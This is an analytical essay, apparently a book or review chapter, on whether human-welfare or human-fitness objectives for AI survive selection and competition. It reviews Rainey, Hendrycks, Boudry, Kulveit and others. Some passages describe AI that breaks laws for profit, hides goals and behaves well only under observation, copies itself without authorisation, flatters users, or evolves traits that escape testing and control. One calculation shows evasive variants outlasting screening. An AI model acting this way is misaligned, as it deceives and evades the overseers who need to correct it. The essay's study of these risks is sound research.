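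How worrying this is depends on how far AI will surpass people. Conitzer allows that researchers may have in mind more modest systems that are only faster than people, or better at certain things, and whose plans people could follow with effort and help. He doubts that human understanding can stretch indefinitely, noting that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. This example is weaker than it looks, because physicists still use the theory to make accurate predictions and build working devices. People may be able to judge some options by their results without fully understanding them, which ants apparently cannot do.

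Conitzer also assumes that people keep roughly the brains they have now, and sets aside the possibility that they merge with machines. If their brains did change, people might come to understand the new options for themselves, but they would then have to decide whether the altered people are still the humans whose welfare the objective covers.

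## Human survival and reproduction as the objective

Births and deaths are easier to observe than welfare, and people can count them without deciding what makes a life good. The objective could therefore be human fitness, meaning expected success in surviving and reproducing. This is still human-centred, but it leaves out how well people's lives go.

### The fitness of an individual, a population and a lineage

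Biologists measure an individual's fitness (W) by the number of surviving offspring it can expect over its whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a widely held view that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A very fit animal can have bad luck and die without young, just as a fragile glass may never break. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In a population of constant size, a new mutation that gives its carriers 5% more offspring than average still has about a 90% chance of dying out by accident.

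For a population, fitness is the growth rate r. If individuals produce offspring at a rate b per year and die at a rate d, then r = b − d, and each individual leaves W = b/d offspring on average. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, W is 2 and the population doubles in about seven years. If both rates are twice as high, W is still 2, but the population doubles in about three and a half years.

Over long periods, the most important thing about a lineage, or line of descent, is whether it continues at all. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with annual plants whose seeds can either germinate or wait in the soil. Suppose that good years and droughts alternate, that waiting seeds never die, and that a germinating seed leaves four new seeds in a good year and none in a drought. A lineage whose seeds all germinate at once quadruples in a good year and dies out in the next drought. If only a third of the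 seeds germinate each year, the lineage doubles in a good year and shrinks by a third in a drought, so it grows by a third every two years. Yet the average yearly multiplier is higher when all the seeds germinate at once, at 2 compared with 1.33.

*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* treats a lineage's persistence as fundamental and its size as secondary. A small lineage spread over many places may be safer than a large one in a single place. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning in the laboratory. It measures fitness by how many microbial lineages die out over a further life cycle, because growth rate alone predicts long-term success poorly.

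### A clear floor and an unclear target

Fitness appeals to people who want a firm objective because governments already register births and deaths, and because hardly anyone disputes extinction as a lower limit. As with fish stocks, the practical limit has to be well above zero, but its purpose of preventing extinction is clear.

The target is much less clear. An AI told to maximise average yearly births would choose the plants that die out, and one told to keep the lineage going would choose the cautious ones. Philosophers have tried to combine such considerations in one formula. Robert Brandon's version, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the expected number of offspring and subtracts a function of how much that number varies, but nobody can specify the function before knowing the details of the case. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey instead define fitness by the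 long-run growth of all the lines of descent that an individual might have. Their formula gives zero if every possible line eventually dies out, so if all human lines must eventually end, everybody's fitness would be zero and the measure could not rank any two futures.

Maximising growth is also self-defeating, because crowding raises death rates or lowers birth rates until W falls to near 1, at whatever population size the surroundings can support. An AI could raise that limit by growing more food or settling other planets, but the end-state would still be as many people as the available resources could keep alive.

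Many biologists use relative fitness, an individual's expected share of the next generation compared with the average. An AI that pursued its owner's relative fitness could succeed by harming the neighbours' children. It would also have no reason to prevent a general decline, since shares add up to 100% however few people are left. Smith and colleagues point out this limitation in the standard models, which treat population size as a fixed input however unfit everyone becomes.

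### Three cases in which fitness and welfare part

Farmed chickens are the standard example of reproductive success without welfare. More than 25 billion are alive at any time, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and people slaughter over 70 billion a year. No other bird is nearly as numerous. Yet many live in crowded sheds, and those bred for meat usually die at about six weeks old.

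Chickens are very successful by population size. But the typical meat bird dies before it can breed, so its own W is zero, and separate breeding flocks produce the next generation. The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether chickens are doing well, and neither depends on what a chicken's six weeks of life are like. The species' success also depends on people continuing to want to eat it. If they switched to meat grown in vats, the population could collapse within a year or two.

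Rich countries with few births show the reverse. South Koreans are prosperous and among the longest-lived people in the world, but Statistics Korea put the country's fertility rate at 0.75 children per woman in 2024, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady without immigration. At a rate of 0.75, each generation is about 36% the size of the one before, and a country of 50 million would have about 1,700 people after ten generations.

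An AI that maximised population growth would treat South Korea's low birth rate as an emergency now. It might make contraception hard to get, or keep girls out of school, since women with less education tend to have more children. An AI that aimed only for persistence could wait, because 50 million people are nowhere near extinction and birth rates may recover. Nearly all children in South Korea survive, so having fewer of them saves few lives. This weakens the argument that small families improve fitness as smaller broods can for birds, which may lose all their chicks if they lay too many eggs and divide the food too thinly.

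In the third case, 10,000 people live on a guarded island where machines make every important decision, much as rangers run a reserve for rare animals. Couples have two surviving children on average, so the population is stable. The islanders' assumed risk of extinction is 0.1% a century, against 1% for a free world of 8 billion people. Over a thousand years, the islanders would have about a 99% chance of surviving, and the free world about 90%. A persistence objective therefore favours the island, while an objective of maximum expected numbers favours the free world, with about 7.2 billion people against 9,900. But if the machines could keep 100 billion people just as safe and just as powerless as the islanders, both objectives would favour that arrangement over the free world.

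The islanders may even be happy. Whether they have lost anything important depends on whether autonomy is one of the goods that make up welfare, and no measure of fitness can settle that. Survival works better as a minimum requirement alongside some other objective than as the objective itself.

### Evolved values as a guide for AI

Evolution might still be useful for finding out what people value. Evolutionary psychology explains behaviour and feelings as products of natural selection, and some people who work on AI alignment propose using it to define the "human values" that an AI should learn.

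One argument for this objective compares AI to a beaver's dam. The dam is part of what Richard Dawkins called the extended phenotype, the effects that an animal's genes have outside its body. Dams have no offspring, so natural selection shapes dam-building to suit the beaver. People likewise make AI, and on this view its makers should build it to serve people's interests and give it none of its own. Those interests are whatever humans evolved to care about, such as fairness, freedom within limits, company and the sight of flowers. Scientists can study these preferences by ordinary methods, whereas moral philosophers have argued for millennia without agreeing.

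Supporters admit that the science is immature and that evolved preferences rank only some outcomes. Almost everyone opposes killing all humans, but human nature doesn't settle how much freedom to give up for social order. The proposal therefore firmly rules out the worst outcomes but leaves much of the end-state open.

Critics reply that ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe evolved too, and that concern for all of humanity came late and is far from universal. Some evolved preferences no longer serve their original purpose. A taste for sugar and fat helped people who were often short of food, but it now contributes to diabetes. It is unclear whether an AI should satisfy that taste or protect the health it once supported. Supporters answer that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their impulses and overrule them, and that AI should help them do so. This is reasonable,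 but the difficult choices then depend on that reflection, and evolutionary psychology only describes the impulses people reflect on.

Another objection is that an AI that maximised human fitness would be pursuing what natural selection favoured instead of anything people want. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but the desires it gave them were for sex, food, status and the company of their children. In ancestral conditions, these desires usually led to more descendants. When contraception separated sex from pregnancy, huge numbers of people started using it. A man who wanted only to maximise his fitness would donate sperm as often as he could, but very few men do.

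The evolutionary-psychology proposal avoids this objection because it aims at people's desires rather than the fitness those desires once served. But the case of contraception also illustrates a risk in selecting AI systems by a score, since they may come to pursue things that merely accompanied a high score during training. The comparison is loose because engineers can inspect and retrain a system, whereas nobody supervised evolution.

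### How shared reproduction aligns interests

The comparison with the dam holds only while AI systems do not reproduce on their own. If they did, their interests could still coincide with people's, depending on how the systems passed from one person to another.

Biologists call transmission from parent to offspring vertical, and transmission between other hosts horizontal. Some insects carry bacteria that they pass only to their young, so the bacteria die out if the insects fail to breed. Transmissible cancers, at the other extreme, spread horizontally. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Paul Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that began as one animal's own cells and now spread from animal to animal as separate lineages. These tumours harm their hosts and have persisted for many generations.

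A toy case shows where the balance lies. Suppose that a partner living in a host can do an amount of harm c, between 0 and 1. The harm cuts the host's offspring from 1 to 1 − c and raises the partner's sideways spread from 1 to 1 + 2c, perhaps because sick hosts shed more germs. If a share v of the partner's transmission runs through the host's offspring, its total success is

v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 + 2c) = 1 + c(2 − 3v).

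Harm is advantageous when 2 − 3v is positive, that is, when v is below two thirds. The table uses c = 0.3, so the host always loses 30% of its offspring.

| Share of transmission through offspring | Success of a harmless partner | Success of a harmful partner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.88 |
| 67% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0% | 1 | 1.60 |

The threshold depends on how much the partner gains by spreading sideways. If each unit of harm adds k units of sideways spread, harm benefits the partner unless v, the share of transmission that runs through families, exceeds k/(1 + k). For k = 9, that threshold is 90%. Software is very easy to copy, so k could be large for AI, and nearly all transmission might have to run through families before human and AI interests coincided. The formula is crude because it ignores the fact that a germ that kills its host quickly loses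 the chance to spread, but greater gains from sideways spread clearly raise the threshold.

With wholly vertical transmission, nobody has to monitor or correct the partner, because harmful variants leave fewer copies and die out. This is the strongest case for fitness as a durable objective. But this process protects the host's reproduction, and it would favour a partner that raised the number of offspring by a fifth while making the host miserable.

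### The human–AI individual

Sometimes two partners become so dependent on each other that they reproduce as one. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. The best-known case is the origin of complex cells, when one microbe came to live inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could go through such a transition, and that starting one would take surprisingly little.

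Natural selection can act on a pair as a unit if pairs differ, if the differences affect how many new pairs they leave, and if the new pairs resemble the old. Rainey argues that outside conditions, which he calls a scaffold, can supply all of this before the partners evolve any means of staying together. His example is an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in glowing red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, started two new ones from each with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds, because the green cells grew faster. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, both colours survived.

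The experiment confirms that selection among communities can overcome an advantage within them, at least while someone keeps choosing which communities continue. Rainey also expects prolonged selection to produce interactions that hold the partners together after the scaffold is gone. He bases this on mathematical models in which such interactions evolve.

In the human version, the scaffold is a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and requires parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Because children already inherit their parents' genes, the law gives each pair of human and AI descendants that resemble it. The scaffold works only if the AI also affects how many children people have, and Rainey thinks phones already do this by influencing health and the choice of a partner. He suggests that copying from one parent would work best, by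 analogy with mitochondria, which would probably come into conflict and let harmful mutations spread if they were inherited from both parents. Hammers also affect human fitness and pass down through families, but unlike the AI they can't learn from their owners and respond within seconds.

Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That is plausible for the law but much less plausible for the evolution that should follow. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria 70 days. Thirty-five human generations would take about a thousand years, and AI systems now change beyond recognition within a few years. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the editors' introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, describes this line of enquiry as more speculative than the others in the collection. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an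 individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's later paper sets out the conditions for a transition without predicting one.

### How AI passes between people now

In the later paper, Rainey separates three routes, and present systems mostly fit the one that doesn't produce a new individual. Companies retrain large language models and keep the improvements, so the systems persist and accumulate changes without having offspring. They may alter the conditions in which people evolve, but no human–AI pair reproduces. The second route is the inherited device, and in the third, AI systems form reproducing lineages of their own and then enter partnerships with people.

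Some inheritance of this kind already happens. Rainey mentions parents who hand down old phones or set up a child's new one with the family's subscriptions and data. But parents mostly pass down settings and records. The model comes from a company, and a child gets the same version as millions of strangers, whatever the parents did with theirs. In the toy case's terms, v is close to zero for the model and perhaps somewhat higher for the personal data around it. Pairs also differ less when everyone uses the same few models, so selection has less variation to act on. Shared reproduction therefore does almost nothing now to align AI with human interests, even in the narrow sense of having children.

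Rainey suggests that businesses may already provide good conditions for such a transition. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If a firm stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects these to select and keep people who complied with the system. Because new staff would be recruited, the AI could spread without its workers having any children, so the mechanism that protects an insect from its bacteria would not protect them.

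### What the human partner might lose

If a human–AI individual evolved through families, people would probably survive, because the pair could not reproduce without them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology report on an article by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg, describes a possible future in which humans supply energy and handle reproduction while AI handles information.

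Mitochondria have a similar role, and by numbers they are even more successful than chickens. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but they have since lost most of their genes and come under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could become essential but subordinate in the same way. Having invented AI would not protect them, he argues, because selection acting on the whole does not depend on which part came first.

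Hochberg is more relaxed, saying that such a change need not be threatening because many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". But stability benefits the whole, and people have welfare to lose by becoming parts of it, whereas a bacterium that became a part presumably had none. In his earlier paper, Rainey considers human groups organised like beehives, in which one line breeds and everyone else works for it. He thinks this very unlikely and calls it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive today, although such groups might reproduce very well.

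Some human welfare would survive, because people who are severely miserable or ill tend to raise fewer children. Other goods, such as the freedom to choose a career, leave a religion or switch off an adviser, lack this protection, because people without them may have just as many children, or more. One could instead ask whether the human–AI pair as a whole would be doing well, but only if the pair were a subject with a life of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that such a pair could acquire some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to count as a single thinking individual. Until it had that organisation, the only welfare at stake might be that of its parts.

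People could protect their autonomy by letting each new generation erase the inherited device and start again. But the more people did this, the less the AI's future would depend on their children, and the weaker its alignment with their reproduction would be.

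## Whether human-centred objectives survive competition and selection

Companies and users copy AI systems in competition with one another, and can do so far faster than families could pass them down through generations. A company may start with a sound objective, whether human welfare or human survival, and then find that products that neglect it sell better. The objective will last only if people keep those products from taking over.

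### The argument from selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will shape AI and will favour selfish systems. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reconstruct his argument in order to criticise it. With the steps numbered, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems differ from one another in their goals, abilities and constraints.
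2. New systems inherit many traits from earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what already works.
3. Some traits make the systems that have them spread more than others.
4. The traits that spread best need not be good for people.
5. Over many rounds of copying, the designers' objective therefore wears away.

The first three steps restate the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. These conditions don't require genes or living things, so they can apply to languages, commercial products and software. An AI system's fitness is the rate at which people or other systems copy it.

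The fourth step is the contentious one. Suppose two firms use AI agents to win contracts. One agent never breaks the law, and the other breaks it whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit. The second agent has all the first one's options plus the illegal ones, so its owner may win more business and rivals may adopt similar agents, even if nobody wanted a lawless AI. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to such agents. He calls an agent "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread it at the expense of others, whatever its intentions.

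The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related case about evolvable AI in the journal PNAS in April 2026. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder setting, where people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem setting, where success depends on an open environment and nobody is in control.

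The danger could arise before AI reaches superhuman intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals despite having no intelligence. It also warns that because people and AI share resources, any system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert some that people need.

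Computer programs already evolve both with and without goals set by people. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on the PNAS paper, describes Tierra, a sealed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives them a goal, yet parasites evolve, followed by parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to commercial AI. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that determine which agents are used to produce new versions.

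### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that 10% of the AI systems in use ignore human interests, and that they spread 10% faster than the rest in each round of copying. The ratio of these systems to all others starts at 10/90, or 1/9, and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. They make up half the population when

(1/9) × 1.1ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 9 / ln 1.1 ≈ 23 rounds.

After 46 rounds they make up 90% of the population. If they started at 1% instead of 10%, they would take 48 rounds to reach half the population, only about twice as long.

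Now suppose that in each round testers find and withdraw a share s of the systems that ignore human interests. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.1(1 − s) each round, so it falls if s is more than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

| Share removed each round | Ratio changes by a factor of | Share of population after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 93% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 50% |
| 9.1% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.935 | 0.4% |
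| 20% | 0.88 | 0.02% |

Testers can therefore miss most of the bad systems in any one round and still eventually drive them out. But the share they must catch rises with the advantage a system gains by ignoring people. If ignoring people let a system spread twice as fast, testers would have to remove half of those systems each round, and if it spread ten times as fast, 90%. False alarms also raise the required share. Testers who wrongly withdrew 5% of the harmless systems would have to catch 13.6% of the harmful ones to offset a 10% advantage.

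The table also assumes that bad systems stay equally easy to catch. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research relays a warning that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for ways of escaping it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose testers remove 20% of the bad systems each round, but one in a thousand bad systems has a trait that cuts its chance of removal to 5%. Over the first 46 rounds, bad systems fall from 10% of the population to about 0.1%, so the testing seems to be working. By then, however, most of the remaining bad systems have the trait. Their share then grows, reaching half the population after about 207 rounds in total.

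How much time this gives people depends on the length of a round. If a round is the release of a new model every six months, 23 rounds take more than eleven years. If a round is a program copying itself once an hour, they take less than a day. The size of the advantage can also change. In a breeder setting, it depends on what buyers want and what regulators punish, and a heavy enough fine could turn the advantage into a disadvantage.

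### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but think this proves little, because the conditions are minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Animals that pass on small random mutations are close to the textbook case of natural selection. Empires that grow without having offspring and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without changing, are marginal cases. The further a population is from the textbook case, the less anyone can infer about it from the behaviour of wild animals.

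Boudry and Friederich find AI far from the textbook case of natural selection at each step of the argument. Variation in nature is mostly small and undirected, whereas engineers make large changes and have some idea of what these will do. Companies also borrow features from competitors, so a new product may inherit from many "parents". They argue that natural selection becomes less effective when features pass so freely between lineages. This may be right about the slow build-up of complex adaptations, but borrowing does little to stop a single harmful but profitable trait from spreading, since competitors can copy it much faster than any lineage could pass it down.

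Their main objection is that although blind selection favours selfishness, the result depends on what people want when they do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. Breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. The dogs varied, inherited their temperaments and left different numbers of offspring, as Lewontin's conditions require, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

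Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over their reproduction. Less dramatic faults can also arise under full control, as when OpenAI's training of GPT-4o rewarded flattery. Domestication answers the claim that AI will evolve a drive to dominate, but a human-centred objective also requires breeders to keep selecting for human welfare when they would gain more by selecting for something else.

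Boudry and Friederich cite industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines competed fiercely, and flying became much safer because passengers cared about safety, regulators set standards and careless companies suffered for it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode standards. But a plane crash is obvious at once, and it kills the airline's own customers. Harm from AI may take years to show, or may fall on people who never bought the product. Competition is likely to make AI safer only where buyers can see the harm and care about it, or where a regulator makes the seller pay for it.

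Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, as they can for a reactor, and its engineers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders of plants and animals knew nothing of DNA for most of history but still chose offspring deliberately. Not understanding the mechanism does make accidents more likely, however. In their own example, potato breeding sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced a poisonous variety.

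A clever system might also work out what its breeders are looking for and behave well only while they watch. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular, because a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to pretend. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection *creates* selfishness. But a badly chosen training signal could also produce an unwanted goal without any evolution, and selection would then favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, and admit that the distinction would be small consolation in a catastrophe.

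### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had anticipated the comparison with dogs. They argue that farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't affect whether people can control the animals. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because of the gap in cognitive ability. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to a bank account and the internet can do many things its owner would dislike.

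The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors think a world in which thousands of users copy and alter models looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which many farmers bred crops without a central plan. He argues that their varieties were less likely to converge on a single type because the farmers wanted different things. This is true of traits on which tastes differ, but breeders with different aims may still share some preferences. Most owners, for example, would probably like an agent that rarely stops to ask permission.

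In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, together with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because testers of complex systems can judge only behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports them. A system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a fault (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Over a million uses, it would fail disastrously about 100 times. Testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure beforehand.

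The reply adds that these failures are more dangerous because usefulness trades off against control. An agent that can do more without supervision is worth more to its owner, so the systems that people most want to copy are also the hardest to oversee. Müller and colleagues say that some current systems have copied themselves without authorisation, which could lead to an ecosystem setting.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance until genetic engineering gave them another way. But a company may run millions of copies of a misjudged model within days, whereas a breeder's mistake about a puppy affects only one dog. He is more persuasive on deception. Markings that fool birds help a moth leave more offspring, but misleading a user usually doesn't help a chatbot get copied, and developers try to train the behaviour out. A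 language model may produce deceptive text because people wrote such text in similar situations. In that case, the lie isn't part of a long-term plan, though Boudry admits that the user is still misled.

They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that caution also harms people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, though by his account the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a weaker principle, reserved for true catastrophes, might apply to AI.

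In practice, the two sides agree on the most important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry supports the ban but expects that somebody will eventually release some, by accident or on purpose. He then expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems hunting feral ones, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he acknowledges an exception, which is that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to the huge gap in intelligence between hunters and prey, and expects tame AI to prevent such a gap from opening.

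Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, approach the matter as regulators would. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to enforce, because nobody has specified when a system passes from one to the other. They would have assessors examine five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
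- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting its own instructions;
- whether something rewards some variants over others, such as a benchmark, sales or success in evading filters;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

A system with all five parts could become a lineage even if each part looked harmless on its own. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models, as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised, and require signed copies that developers can revoke. These rules are clear enough to audit, but none includes a number. Based on the screening calculation, two numbers seem worth measuring: how much faster an unwanted variant spreads, and what share of its copies the developer can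 find and remove in each round.

### Institutions that need people

Selection could weaken a human-centred objective even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them unintentionally, because the institutions depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and obey the law. The paper suggests that the unintended influence may well be the larger of the two, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

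In the economy, this influence works through wages. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Businesses provide what ordinary people want because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work more cheaply, most income would go to the owners of AI instead, and businesses would have less reason to serve everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues name several pressures towards this outcome. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that don't, software is much easier to duplicate than a trained worker, and people who expect automation may stop learning the skills that would have kept them employed.

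States depend on people for revenue, which can protect those people's interests. Suppose that educating a citizen costs the government 10 and adds 15 to the taxes she later pays. Even a selfish government would build schools. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only 4 to her taxes, the same government would close the schools unless someone forced it to keep them open. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens, so they can listen to them less, and they use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

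Soldiers and police officers are another check on rulers, because they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats the people they come from may lose their support. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check and make protest easier to suppress. Ideologies face a similar limit, since one that kills or impoverishes its followers eventually runs short of them. That limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and consumed among themselves.

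Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing relative influence from losing the means to live. Suppose consumers now direct 70 of every 100 units of spending. If the economy grows twentyfold while their spending doubles, they will be twice as rich but direct only 7% of the total. A hedonist, or a government that measured welfare by income, might be content with that. In the more extreme version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. The loss of influence could lead to this, because people who direct only 7% of spending have little power to stop it.

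These pressures reinforce one another. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, but the companies can spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system faithful to its designers isn't enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

### Whether people would resist

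Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He doubts that people would put up with the changes they describe. He observes that their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas in real societies people also push back through unions, churches, parties and mobs, often before a technology has fully arrived. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

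Jedlička predicts that the mere expectation of very powerful AI may cause a break in social life, which he calls a social singularity. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke bans, strikes or violent conflict, even if it is false. Countries may then take different paths, and trends may reverse. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that people will steadily lose power. It is a weaker reason for optimism, because a violent conflict over AI might leave people worse off, and Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would usually succeed.

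Whether public opposition succeeds depends largely on its timing. Strikes work while employers need workers, and protests work while the police might hesitate to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice their loss of influence and organise against it, but argue that losing influence in one area weakens resistance in the others. If so, opposition that would succeed early might fail ten years later. Jedlička's argument implies that opposition will come early, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

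Some evidence suggests that institutions can outlive the need that produced them. Rich democracies pay large pensions to people who have stopped working, mainly because pensioners vote and have families who care about them. But these countries still rely on younger workers, so their example doesn't show what a state would do if it needed nobody's labour.

Several 2026 papers try to make the idea more precise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. The paper scores present influence from 0 to 1 and separately estimates how likely a loss is to be permanent. This separation is useful because a country that hands many decisions to AI but can take them back next year is in a very different position from one that can't.

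*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index of disempowerment for a person who takes advice from an AI. The index is what she could have achieved without the adviser minus what she can expect to achieve given how she actually responds to its advice. Both amounts are measured by the goals she had at the outset, so an adviser cannot improve its score by changing what she wants. If she could have reached 70 alone and can now expect 85, the index is −15 and she has gained. If she comes to rely on the adviser and it steers her to 50, the index is 20. The paper acknowledges that people lose skills they stop practising, so what she could once do alone becomes a poor guide to what she could do alone now.

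*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes the gradual loss of human control to short-sighted politics. In its account, institutions come to allocate resources to whatever attracts most attention, and careful human deliberation comes to seem a slow and expensive obstacle. Officials then delegate more to AI, and people lose the ability to judge its decisions and eventually to contest them. Each step is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish the paper's claim that short-sightedness is the *primary* mechanism. A far-sighted government might also delegate too much if it feared falling behind a rival.

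### Who selects when AI helps to build AI

The case for domestication assumes that people are the breeders. Boudry and Friederich wrote that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 on its own by competing in the wild, and people still decide which models companies release. But people need not do all the development work between releases. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model already writes new versions of coding agents, and people supply the tests.

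AI could do much of the research while people still decide what the research is for and which of the resulting models to keep. Similarly, a kennel owner who leaves the feeding and training to assistants is still the breeder if she chooses which dogs mate. The share of work that AI does is therefore only indirect evidence about who controls selection. It would be more informative to measure what share of the tests AI designs and how often people overrule its recommendations about what to keep.

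Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI did take over those choices, selection would still not be blind, because a very intelligent system would have no reason to leave its successors to trial and error when it could design them according to explicit criteria. This is a good reply to the prediction that evolution will produce digital predators, but it gives little reason to think a human-centred objective would survive. That would depend on whether the AI's criteria were the ones people had intended.

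Even small errors might matter if they accumulate. Suppose each generation of AI passes on to the next 99% of what its designers intended. After 50 generations, only about 60% is left (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). If people restore the original criteria after every fifth generation, the loss never exceeds 5%. These percentages mean little in practice, because real errors might cancel out or a single one might ruin everything. Regular correction has an advantage whatever the exact figures, but only if people can recognise what has changed. If they ask an AI system of the latest generation to check, its judgement may contain the same errors they are looking for.

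## Conservation goals that are not centred on humans

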